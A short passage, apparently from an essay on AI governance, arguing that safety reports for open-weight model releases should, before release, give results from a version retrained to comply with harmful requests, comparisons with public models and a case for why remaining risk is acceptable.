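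Because an open release is permanent, its safety report needs particular kinds of evidence more than it needs length. The most useful evidence would be results from a version retrained to comply with harmful requests, a comparison with models that are already public, and an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could report all this about a small model in five or ten pages, but it would have to do so before the release, while it could still decide to keep the weights private.
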